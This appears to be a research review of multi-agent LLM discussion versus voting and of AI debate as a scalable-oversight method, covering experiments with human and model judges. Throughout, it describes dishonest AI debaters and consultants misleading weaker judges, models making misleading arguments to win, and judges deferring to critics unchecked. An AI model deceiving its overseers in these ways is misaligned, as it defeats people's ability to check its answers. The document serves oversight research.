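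Voting can also lower accuracy. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on half of a test's yes-or-no questions and 30% of the time on the rest. Its average is still 60%, but a majority vote among five attempts gets 99% of the first half right and 16% of the second, for an average of 58%. Voting favors the answer the model already gives most often, so it helps when the model is usually but not always right, and it can't supply an ability the model lacks.

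To show that the exchange itself helps, researchers have to show that discussion beats a vote among separate attempts that use as much computation. Three models that discuss for three rounds write nine answers, so many researchers compare them with a vote among nine separate attempts. This still favours discussion, because the models also spend computation on reading each other's answers. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) counts tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. If K models discuss for T rounds and each reads only the others' latest answers, the discussion uses as many tokens as KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r separate attempts, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt. For five models, three rounds and an r of one half, that is 15 + 20 = 35 attempts.

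### Discussion against voting

An early benchmark by Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023), *Should we be going MAD?*, tested several forms of discussion on seven sets of questions, mainly with GPT-3.5. Discussion didn't reliably beat voting or other ways of combining repeated attempts, and its results depended heavily on the settings. In one format, a second model plays a "devil" that contradicts the first, even when the first is right. Telling the devil to agree most of the time raised accuracy on medical exam questions by about 15%, which moved the format from worst to best. More disagreement worked better on arithmetic puzzles designed to mislead intuition, so someone without an answer key would have trouble knowing which setting to use.

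In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of voting from that of discussion. They recorded the majority among the opening answers of five copies of a model, then let the copies discuss and vote again. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Model | One answer | Vote before discussion | Vote after two rounds | Vote after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
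| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Discussion took more computation than the first vote and usually produced worse answers, though the effect varied by task. For the Qwen model, two rounds of discussion reduced arithmetic accuracy from 99% to 76% but raised accuracy on commonsense questions from 83.0% to 85.7%.

### Why talking may leave accuracy unchanged

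Choi and colleagues explain these results with an idealised model of influence. Each copy gives every possible answer a weight and chooses an answer with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the copy increases each answer's weight by one for every copy that gave that answer, including itself.

Suppose five copies each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. If four answer correctly, adding the five answers to the weights gives 7 and 3, and the probability rises to 0.7. If only two do, the weights become 5 and 5, and it falls to 0.5. On average three answer correctly, which gives weights of 6 and 4 and leaves the probability at 0.6. Choi and colleagues prove that the expected probability stays the same in every later round, a pattern known as a martingale. Meanwhile the copies' answers become more alike,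 which reduces what a final vote can add.

The proof assumes that copies count answers and ignore the reasons for them, and that each copy's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the copies it reads. The first assumption is the doubtful one, since a copy that notices a mistake in another copy's working should give that answer less weight. To test how much this could help, Choi and colleagues made any copy that reached the right answer keep it. Average accuracy after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%, but this required the answer key. When they instead encouraged copies to follow the majority, accuracy reached about 76%, slightly less than the simple vote.

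Sajjadi Mohammadabadi offers a more general way to predict whether discussion will help. Suppose that in each round a wrong copy becomes right with probability 0.3, and a right copy becomes wrong with probability 0.1. Accuracy then moves towards 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%, wherever it starts. A model that begins at 60% rises to 66% after one round, while one that begins at 85% falls to 81%. Discussion with the same revision rates can therefore raise accuracy on a hard test and lower it on an easy one.

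In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) observed copies of a model giving up right answers. They compared ten copies that discussed their answers with ten that revised them alone, using the same instructions. Discussion used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens and was equally or less accurate. In the worst cases, copies adopted the majority's answer 85.5% of the time, and on 32.3% of problems the group produced the right answer but voted for a different one.

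### Recent comparisons at equal cost

The largest recent test, *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), covered 23 open models. It compared a three-round discussion among three copies of each model with a vote among nine separate answers from the same model.

| Task | One answer | Discussion | Vote among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| Grade-school maths | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
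| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Commonsense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Discussion clearly beat a single answer on the last three tasks. It tied with voting on every task except commonsense questions, where it did worse, and it used 3.4 times as many tokens in total. Discussion didn't beat voting in teams of different models either. The 80 mixed teams averaged 88.4% after discussion and 89.4% when their models voted instead.

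The exchanges did correct some mistakes. Teams of identical copies overturned 42.9% of wrong initial majorities, and mixed teams overturned 63.7%. Corrections outnumbered harmful changes, contrary to the idealised model. But nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange, and voting over the same number of answers worked at least as well. Ferreira and colleagues also found that long transcripts had exceeded the models' context windows without producing an error. Fixing this removed a 1.8-point deficit for discussion, so some earlier negative results may understate how well discussion works.

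Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, several communicating models had beaten a single answer, but in 53 of them the advantage disappeared against a baseline that combined repeated attempts. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this proportion may not hold for the whole field. In a new test on 250 hard multiple-choice questions, five copies of Llama 3.1-8B scored 56.7% after discussing. Voting with the same number of tokens would score an estimated 58.1%, though given the uncertainty, discussion could still be better by up to 3.5 points. When the copies instead received messages from discussions of unrelated questions, they still scored 55.0%.

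Some evidence favors discussion. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) found that, as computation increases, systems in which models read one another's answers keep improving after voting has stopped, especially on harder tasks. The best result was 7.1 points above a single reasoned answer and used 20 times the computation. Discussion may therefore be worth the extra computation once further votes add nothing. *PACE* estimates discussion's advantage over sampling at about two points, but this figure is read from published curves and doesn't match the computation used on each question.

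*Think More or Read More?* (2026) describes a tradeoff in theory where, with a fixed token budget, every answer a model reads leaves it less room to reason. Discussion can therefore do better only if reading the other answers lets the model solve problems that more reasoning wouldn't. A comparison by Tran and Kiela, one of the nine in the *PACE* audit, gave a single model and a discussion the same number of tokens for private reasoning, and the single model generally matched or beat the discussion.

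Discussion should help most when each participant knows something the others don't. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi asked five copies of Llama to choose among four candidates. All five saw evidence for a wrong candidate, and each also saw part of the evidence for the right one. A single copy with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time. The five copies were right 18.2% of the time after discussing, which is worse than guessing. Voting with nearly the same amount of compute was right 1.0% of the time. Every copy mentioned all of its own evidence in only 6% of cases. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model got none of 50 such problems right, although it solved them all when it had the full evidence. Private reasoning made up 94% of its text.

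Most of these tests use models much weaker than the best current ones. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because the strongest ones make too few mistakes on common benchmarks for discussion to correct. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, studied newer models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, on opinion questions with no right answer. The models kept their original choice in 92% to 97% of comparisons, even when they were told to be hostile and expressed much more disagreement. If they keep their answers to factual questions as often, discussion will do little to raise or lower their accuracy.

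### Training models on their discussions

Researchers have also used discussion to produce training data, so that they might keep its benefit while running only one model. In *Debate, Train, Evolve*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) did this without ground-truth answers. Three models criticised their own and each other's reasoning until they agreed or a vote decided the answer. The researchers then trained one model, rewarding it mainly for reproducing the group's answer and less for correct formatting and brevity.

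Training raised accuracy on GSM-Plus, a set of altered school maths problems, by an average of 8.9 points across six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The trained model, answering alone, scored 2.4 points higher than the three-model discussion. Models trained on a different set of school problems also gained about five points on GSM-Plus, so they hadn't merely memorised answers. But one model lost 2.4 points on ordinary school maths, and a second round of training helped little or made results worse.

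The experiment doesn't show that discussion caused the gains. Srivastava and colleagues compared the trained model with the original and with discussion, but not with a model trained on votes among separate answers. Votes alone could have provided much of the same training signal. The training data included problems on which the models agreed immediately, and removing those problems lowered accuracy by an average of 4.4 points, although it also left less data.

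*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used ground truth to reward the model. Its method, Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning, samples eight solutions to a maths problem and shows the model two of them, typically one for each of the two most common answers. The model then writes new solutions. Both the original and the new solutions receive a reward of +1 if the final answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong. The baseline is reinforcement learning on the original solutions alone.

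| Qwen3-8B, average over four maths tests | Baseline training | Self-debate training |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 52.7% | 56.3% |
| Vote among five | 54.2% | 56.7% |
| Five copies after one exchange | 53.6% | 61.6% |

The exchange slightly reduced accuracy with baseline training, but with self-debate training it raised accuracy 4.9 points above the opening vote. This suggests that models can learn to judge competing solutions instead of counting them. When Liu and colleagues add this ability to the idealised model, accuracy rises with each round, but by less each time.

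The comparison still doesn't use equal computation, because the discussion doubles the number of answers. Without discussion, the same trained model reached 65.0% with 32 votes per problem on three of the tests and four on the other. The method also generates extra solutions during training, which may account for part of its gain. Its rewards require an answer key, so it can't directly train a model on questions that nobody can check.

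### Why agreement is weak evidence

Even when discussion improves answers, it gives an overseer little reason to trust them. In the experiments above, no weaker party has to decide which argument to believe, and researchers score the final answer with an answer key. The scores therefore don't measure whether someone without the key could tell right answers from wrong ones.

Participants also gain nothing by exposing a mistake. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test on multiple-choice questions, the five copies unanimously gave a wrong answer to 16.4% of questions after discussing, compared with 2.4% when they answered separately. An overseer who treated unanimity as a sign of truth would therefore accept nearly seven times as many errors after discussion. Copies that answer separately each attempt the problem, even if they share some blind spots, whereas after a discussion four of them may have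 just adopted the fifth's answer.

In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), Chen, Niu and colleagues found that models told to seek consensus discarded useful disagreements. Models assigned to opposite sides kept disagreeing but made misleading arguments to win.

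## Experiments where the debaters see evidence the judge cannot

Unlike a discussion among models, a debate has a judge to persuade, and testing it requires a judge who is less able than the debaters. In 2018 no AI system could out-argue a person, so Irving and colleagues suggested replacing "thinks better" with "knows more" as the debaters' advantage. The debaters would see a picture or a text, and the judge would see only the small parts of it that the debaters chose to reveal.

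Hiding evidence is a convenient substitute because the judge can't work out the answer alone, but the researchers can look it up. However, it covers only disadvantages that more information would remove, such as not having read a novel. A judge who can't follow a proof would still be at a disadvantage after being given all of it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, predicts that the future gap between judges and AI systems will include much more than information.

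In all the experiments below, one debater defends the right answer and the other a wrong one, so they measure only judge accuracy.

### Handwritten digits

The first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that Irving and colleagues had trained to name a digit from a few bright pixels picked at random. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

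In the debate, both players saw the whole image and each claimed a digit. They took turns revealing one bright pixel at a time, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits fitted the revealed pixels better. A player couldn't misreport a pixel but could pick a misleading one. The players were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations against the judge before each move. For each image, the dishonest player could try all nine wrong digits, and the honest player won only if it beat every one of them.

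Irving and colleagues also ran a version in which the liar didn't have to name a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar free to change its claim | Debate, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With four pixels, debate added 37 points when the liar had to commit to one lie and 11.5 when it didn't. Most of the 37-point gain therefore came from the commitment, which let the honest player choose pixels that were evidence against that particular lie.

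The liar succeeded mostly by falsely claiming that the digit was an 8 or a 9. For instance, it could easily pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that players could reveal only bright pixels. An honest player could have disproved the 8 by showing a dark gap where an 8 has a stroke, but the rules didn't allow it.

The experiment compared debate with random pixels, not with pixels chosen by a single adviser. The judge would presumably have done better with an honest adviser choosing all six pixels than with debate or random pixels, since nobody would have been working against the adviser. The experiment doesn't show how much worse the judge would have done than with debate if a single adviser might be lying.

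### Arguments about stories the judge could skim

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) next tested written arguments with human judges in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They took questions from QuALITY, the reading test that Guan and Hou later used. Most passages were science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Fourteen professional writers each read a story, argued for an assigned answer in up to 500 characters, and picked one to three short snippets as evidence. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

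The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose between a right and a wrong answer. In one condition they had only the story, in another they also had both writers' snippets, and in the last they had the story, the snippets and the arguments. The snippets raised accuracy, which was highest when judges had them without the arguments. In a follow-up survey, a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments.

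These writers hadn't seen each other's arguments, so they couldn't point out each other's mistakes. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired ten writers to rebut the existing arguments. They kept only the better-performing half of the 32 judges from a pilot and allowed up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges could abstain, and each of two payment rules made abstaining worthwhile below a different level of confidence. The table compares the results for judges who had seen the rebuttals with those for judges who had only the story and snippets.

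| Abstaining pays below | Arguments and rebuttals? | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% confidence | No | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60% confidence | Yes | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| 75% confidence | No | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 75% confidence | Yes | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no statistically significant difference under either rule. Two readers gave a sample of the arguments and rebuttals an average grade of more than 7 out of 10, so poor writing isn't an obvious explanation.

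### Skilled human debaters and a hidden story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of question but never let the judge open the story. They also chose questions that a single quotation was unlikely to settle. The 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. In 91% of debates, the judge's first estimate lay between 45% and 55%, so judges answering without a debate would have done little better than chance.

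The debaters wrote up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they were genuine. After each round, the judge could ask questions and decided whether to continue. In consultancy, one person defended an answer that was right half the time. This person had twice the character limit of a debater, so the judge received as much text per round as in a debate.

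Judges reached the correct verdict after 84% of human debates, compared with 74% of human consultancies. If debate and consultancy were equally good, a gap this large would appear about 4% of the time. The comparison wasn't fully controlled, because Michael and colleagues added consultancy only four months into the study and the group of debaters changed along the way.

Judges also reported how confident they were. Their score was log₂ p − 0.05t, where p is the probability they gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who reports 50% immediately scores −1. The average was −0.89 for human debates and −1.24 for human consultancies. By this measure, judges would have done better to report 50% immediately than to go through a consultancy, even though three-quarters of their consultancy verdicts were right. Consultancies took longer than debates (4.0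 rounds compared with 2.7), and judges tended to be overconfident after them.

The advantage of debate disappeared when GPT-4 argued in place of humans. Human judges were right 78% of the time after its debates and 80% after its consultancies, a difference well within chance. GPT-4 was worse than humans at defending wrong answers. As a consultant with a wrong answer, it misled the judge 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants. Judges made more mistakes when GPT-4 defended the right answer, reaching the wrong verdict in 26% of those consultancies.

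Michael and colleagues also read the human sessions that ended in a wrong verdict, about 25 for each procedure. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had neglected important evidence. In 38% the judge had overlooked a clear argument, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. The most common problem in consultancy, found in 52% of failures, was that the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. They expect debate's advantage to grow with skill, because better debaters would neglect less evidence and better consultants would hide more of it, though they acknowledge that dishonest debaters would improve too.

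### Models that select their most persuasive arguments

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a positive result with AI debaters. Two copies of a model argued for three rounds over a QuALITY story that the judge couldn't see, and software checked their quotations against the text. To make the debaters more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had the model write up to 16 versions of each argument. A second model, which hadn't seen the story, picked the version most likely to convince a judge. This selection doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so an overseer could use it on questions whose answers are unknown.

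Twenty-one people who had passed a screening stage judged debates on 47 test questions. Language models judged the same debates and a larger set. The table compares the results with those of Michael and colleagues.

| Study | Debaters | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
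| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human judges were wrong in 12% of the GPT-4 Turbo debates and 22% of the consultancies. A language model that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, and debate closed about 60% of the gap between a model with no help and that one. Letting the human judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy. Their more confident verdicts were more accurate. Discarding verdicts with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and 94% of the remaining verdicts were right. Bowman favours this kind of tradeoff between accuracy and the number of questions answered.

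Khan and colleagues then tested whether persuasive skill helps or hinders judges in finding the right answer. They ran a tournament among 20 debaters, made from four models with different amounts of selection and revision, and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess, where a debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win 64% of the time. They gave each debater one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. The rating for right answers was higher, and the difference grew with the debater's overall skill. Judges were also more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive.

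In consultancy, judges became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive. Part of this decline follows from the design, because half of the answers assigned to consultants are wrong. A consultant that always convinced the judge would therefore produce exactly 50% accuracy. Debate has no such limit, since two copies of a model can't both win. The rise in judges' accuracy under debate is therefore better evidence for debate than its contrast with the decline in consultancy.

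The rise may be due to the models' honesty training rather than to any advantage in arguing for the truth. Khan and colleagues noticed that debaters assigned the wrong answer would often concede. They chose the most tempting wrong answers to reduce this problem, but they don't know whether their results would hold for models that are willing and able to deceive.

### Why the results differ

The results probably differ mainly because of how well the judges could do without the debate. In the two-turn trial by Parrish and colleagues, judges who saw no arguments still had the story and the quoted snippets, and they answered about 75% of questions correctly. Judges in the later experiments started near 50% or 60% and had no evidence except what the debate supplied. The later experiments therefore counted the benefit of the quotations as part of the benefit of debate, while Parrish and colleagues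 gave the quotations to both groups and measured only what the arguments added.

A test by Khan and colleagues supports this reading. They gave a GPT-4 Turbo judge the debaters' quotations alone, their arguments alone, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations mainly helped the debater defending the wrong answer.

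Debate length has less effect on judges' accuracy. When Khan and colleagues varied debates from one round to six, model judges did best after one or two. The weaker judges became clearly less accurate in longer debates, while GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same. People may benefit more than models from a second round, based on the errors of those who stopped after the first.

The debaters' skill matters, especially in choosing evidence. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human debaters quoted 362 characters of new text per round, while GPT-4 quoted 127, and 35% of the text that GPT-4 quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. When Khan and colleagues' human judges got a debate wrong, the most common cause was a weak case from the honest debater, usually because that debater had chosen poor quotations.

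All these text experiments used free-form debate, in which the judge reads the whole exchange and forms an overall view. The protocols in complexity theory instead narrow the dispute to one claim that the judge can check. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study the limits of free-form debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

### Consultants who must defend a wrong answer

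Consultancy may look bad in these experiments only because half the consultants have to argue for the wrong answer. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges with a human consultant were right 74% of the time overall, but 60% of the time when the consultant defended the wrong answer. If consultants were evenly split between right and wrong answers, judges were right about 88% of the time when the consultant defended the right one.

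If a share h of consultants defend the right answer, judge accuracy is 0.88h + 0.60(1 − h). Accuracy matches debate's 84% when h is about 0.86 and is nearly 87% when h is 0.95. This assumes that judges behave as they did in the experiment. In practice they would probably trust a mostly honest consultant more and catch fewer of its lies.

Michael and colleagues chose an even split between honest and lying consultants as a worst case of ordinary training. The split also gives the judge the same starting point as in a debate. In their results, judges were about four points less accurate with debate than with an honest consultant, and 24 points more accurate than with a lying one. Whether debate is the better choice therefore depends on how often the consultant would lie, which an overseer may not know.

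Researchers disagree about whether the consultant should choose its own answer. In the comments on the online post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, one reader granted that this is more realistic in some ways, but argued that scalable oversight has to be tested against an adversary. A commenter on the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues proposed a compromise. The consultant would write eight arguments for each answer and submit whichever of the 16 the judge finds most convincing. The answer it defends would then depend on what the judge rewards, much as it would after training. The commenter pointed out that this assumes the consultant can predict the judge perfectly, which no current model can do.

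### Better evidence or better reasoning

Another objection is that debate in these experiments works like a search engine, finding the relevant passage for the judge without improving anyone's reasoning. Elasky and colleagues describe the results in roughly this way, saying that debate can beat consultancy on hidden passages by bringing evidence from the passage to the judge's attention. The digit experiment is the clearest case because its judge was a fixed classifier that couldn't follow an argument or suspect a motive. The whole improvement therefore came from the choice of pixels and the restriction to two candidate digits.

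The objection is largely right, but finding evidence is harder when the person searching may want to hide it. Human consultants showed the judge more of the story than debaters did (5.8% against 3.5%), yet judges made more mistakes with consultants. The judges lacked the passage that a dishonest consultant preferred not to quote and that an opponent would have had a reason to supply.

Michael and colleagues suggest that opposition also helps because the judge can reasonably believe a claim without seeing a quotation if the opponent, who has read the story, doesn't dispute it. This would explain why debaters needed less evidence than consultants. It requires the judge to draw an inference from the opponent's silence, of the kind Shin described for arbitrators. The test with quotations alone is evidence against this explanation for model judges, which did better without the arguments. Human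 judges may be better at noticing what an opponent leaves unanswered.

The judge needs to know that the quotations are real. Khan and colleagues concede that without a tool for checking them, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer is correct. With the tool, their set-up resembles economic models in which experts can withhold evidence but can't fake it.

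A judge who can check only some of the debaters' claims may do worse than one who can check none. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, a 2026 forum post, describes debates between two copies of Llama 3.3 70B about three invented continents. The judge couldn't read the descriptions of the continents but could ask another model a limited number of yes-or-no questions about whether the text supported a claim. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

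| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not run |

The figures for 20 checks come from only 39 debates, and the others come from 318. The larger judge mostly went wrong when the checking model rejected an honest claim over a detail. In one case, the text confirmed that a penalty had been paid but didn't mention whether anyone had disputed it, so the checking model marked the claim that it "was paid without dispute" as false. The smaller judge more often checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, and then trusted the rest of that debater's case.

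The 1.9% is suspiciously low for a judge with no evidence. In the one example the post gives, the right answer cites exact figures and the wrong one doesn't, which may have been enough for the judge to pick out the right answer. A test in which the judge answered directly, without a debate, would settle this, but the post doesn't report one.

Verified quotations work for stories because a short passage can often show that an answer is wrong. In mathematics, a judge may see the mistaken step and still miss the mistake because they don't understand the step. When Kenton and colleagues gave judges the same information as the debaters, debate no longer reliably beat direct answering.

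## Experiments where the judge sees the whole problem

When the debaters have no hidden evidence, they can help only by directing the judge's attention or by supplying reasoning and knowledge that the judge lacks. This is a harder test than one with hidden evidence, because the judge can attempt the problem alone, and the debaters can talk it out of a right answer with a bad argument.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared debate with consultancy and direct answering on nine tasks, using 128 questions from each. Every question had one right answer and one wrong answer. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In five others, on subjects such as arithmetic, logic and graduate-level science, the judge and debaters saw the same text, and in the ninth they saw the same text and images. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for three rounds in front of one of four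 judges.

Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on all the tasks. Debate compared less favourably with direct answering. The table covers the five text tasks in which the judge sees the whole problem.

| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |
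| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma was too weak to learn much from the arguments, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had no disadvantage that debate could make up for. Of the other two judges, only GPT-3.5 clearly gained (p = 0.037). If the two methods were equally good, a difference this large would appear 3.7% of the time in a single comparison, but about 14% of the time in at least one of four independent comparisons, so this is weak evidence for debate.

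One suggested explanation is that fine-tuning had prepared these models to answer questions rather than weigh arguments. Asking the judges to reason before giving a verdict didn't help, and three rounds of debate worked no better than one.

Kenton and colleagues also looked separately at cases where the debater or consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. When judges could see the whole problem, they were about equally accurate after debate and consultancy. But they rejected many more wrong answers after debate than after consultancy, and accepted slightly fewer right ones, which is a useful trade if the verdicts are used as rewards.

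### Letting the critic agree

In all the earlier debates, one side had to defend a wrong answer. Elasky and colleagues instead let the critic agree with the proposer, and asked the judge whether the proposer's answer was right. They used 976 competitive programming problems, whose solutions can be scored by hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids and produce an exact output grid. They tested five pairs of models, each pair from a single company. The stronger model in each pair acted as both proposer and critic, and the weaker one judged.

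They score the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. It is the average of two F1 scores, one for each kind of answer. The F1 score for right answers is 2PR/(P + R), where precision, P, is the share of answers the judge calls right that are right, and recall, R, is the share of right answers that the judge calls right. The score for wrong answers is calculated the same way.

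Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 54 of the right answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. It therefore rejects 34 answers, 28 of which are wrong. For right answers, precision is 54/66 and recall is 54/60, so F1 is 0.86. For wrong answers, precision is 28/34 and recall is 28/40, so F1 is 0.76. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.81. A judge that accepted every answer would have an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of 0.375, because it would never identify a wrong answer.

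| Debaters and judge | Task | Consultancy | Debate | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 0.766 | 0.906 | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Grids | 0.615 | 0.773 | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
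| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.741 | 0.739 | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

With a simpler prompt, the judge in the larger Qwen pair gave better verdicts after consultancy, which cut debate's gain over consultancy from 14.0 points to 7.3. Elasky and colleagues therefore report a range of 7 to 16 points for the three successful pairs.

Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge wrongly accepted an answer in 16.0% of cases after consultancy and 8.7% after debate, while wrong rejections stayed at about 3.5%. The proposer was right about 74% of the time, so the chance that an accepted answer was right rose from about 81% to 89%.

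One programming problem asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. A node's subtree is the node and everything below it. The proposer's program rejected only totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, found no mistake and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum. The judge then built a three-node test that neither debater had tried, worked out that the sizes add up to at least 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and saw that the program allowed smaller totals.

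The critic's opening assessment produced the whole gain. Later rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them 94% to 99% of the time. The extra text doesn't explain the gain either, at least on code. When a second consultant independently answered and defended its answer, the larger Qwen pair's score didn't change significantly and the smaller pair's fell by 5.6 points.

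### The gap between critic and judge

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate can help only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the criticism instead of deferring to it. To test whether judges checked, they had Claude Opus review transcripts of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had verified anything itself. The table gives macro-F1 for the judge with the answer alone, for the critic, and for the judge after one critique. The critic's scores are calculated from the error counts in the paper.

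| Pair | Judge alone | Critic | Judge with critique | Judge checked, answer alone | Judge checked, with critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Opus | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 98% | 100% |
| Larger Qwen | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 94% | 97% |
| gpt-oss | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 67% | 16% |
| Smaller Qwen | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 61% | 25% |

When the critic was clearly better than the judge, the judge improved to about the critic's level. In the other two pairs, the judge had little to gain by following the critic and also mostly stopped checking. In one gpt-oss debate, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when its input was 0. The judge drew up a table of test cases, wrongly took the program to have a special rule for 0, and accepted it with 99% confidence.

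The evidence is better for the first condition than for the second. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show whether checking matters separately. No person verified the AI reviewer's labels. Even where debate worked, there are signs that the judge deferred to the critic. According to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The critic's mistakes probably fall on harder questions, which would explain part of the drop, but the post concedes that the judge is likely "just rubber stamping".

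If so, the verdict is about as reliable as the critic, and these experiments didn't reward the critic for winning. The commenter who wanted scalable oversight tested against an adversary called this set-up a "scaffolded grader", and the team agreed that its format isn't adversarial.

The same commenter worried that macro-F1 favours whichever method makes the judge accept and reject in more equal numbers. The team replied that, for the larger Qwen pair, random verdicts with the same acceptance rates would score 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy. That accounts for about one point of the fourteen-point gap between the methods. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 points for that pair and about 11 for each of the grid pairs.

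Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues call theirs a hypothesis. The grid puzzles were harder than the programming problems and were given to the most capable models, so general ability could explain some of the pattern. But a follow-up within one pair supports the role of the gap. When the larger Qwen model replaced the smaller one as judge of the same debates, the consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.805 while the debate score barely changed, so the gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The smaller judge with a critique scored 0.85, higher than the larger judge with the answer alone (0.80), so a critic can partly substitute for a better judge.

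Results on competition mathematics, which the team added in June 2026, show why the choice of baseline matters. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after debate, 0.682 after consultancy and 0.750 when it saw only the answer. In consultancy, the proposer's defence of its own answer misled the judge. Debate avoided that harm but did not improve on showing the answer alone. Debate beat both baselines for the larger Qwen pair but did worse than showing the answer alone for the smaller pair.

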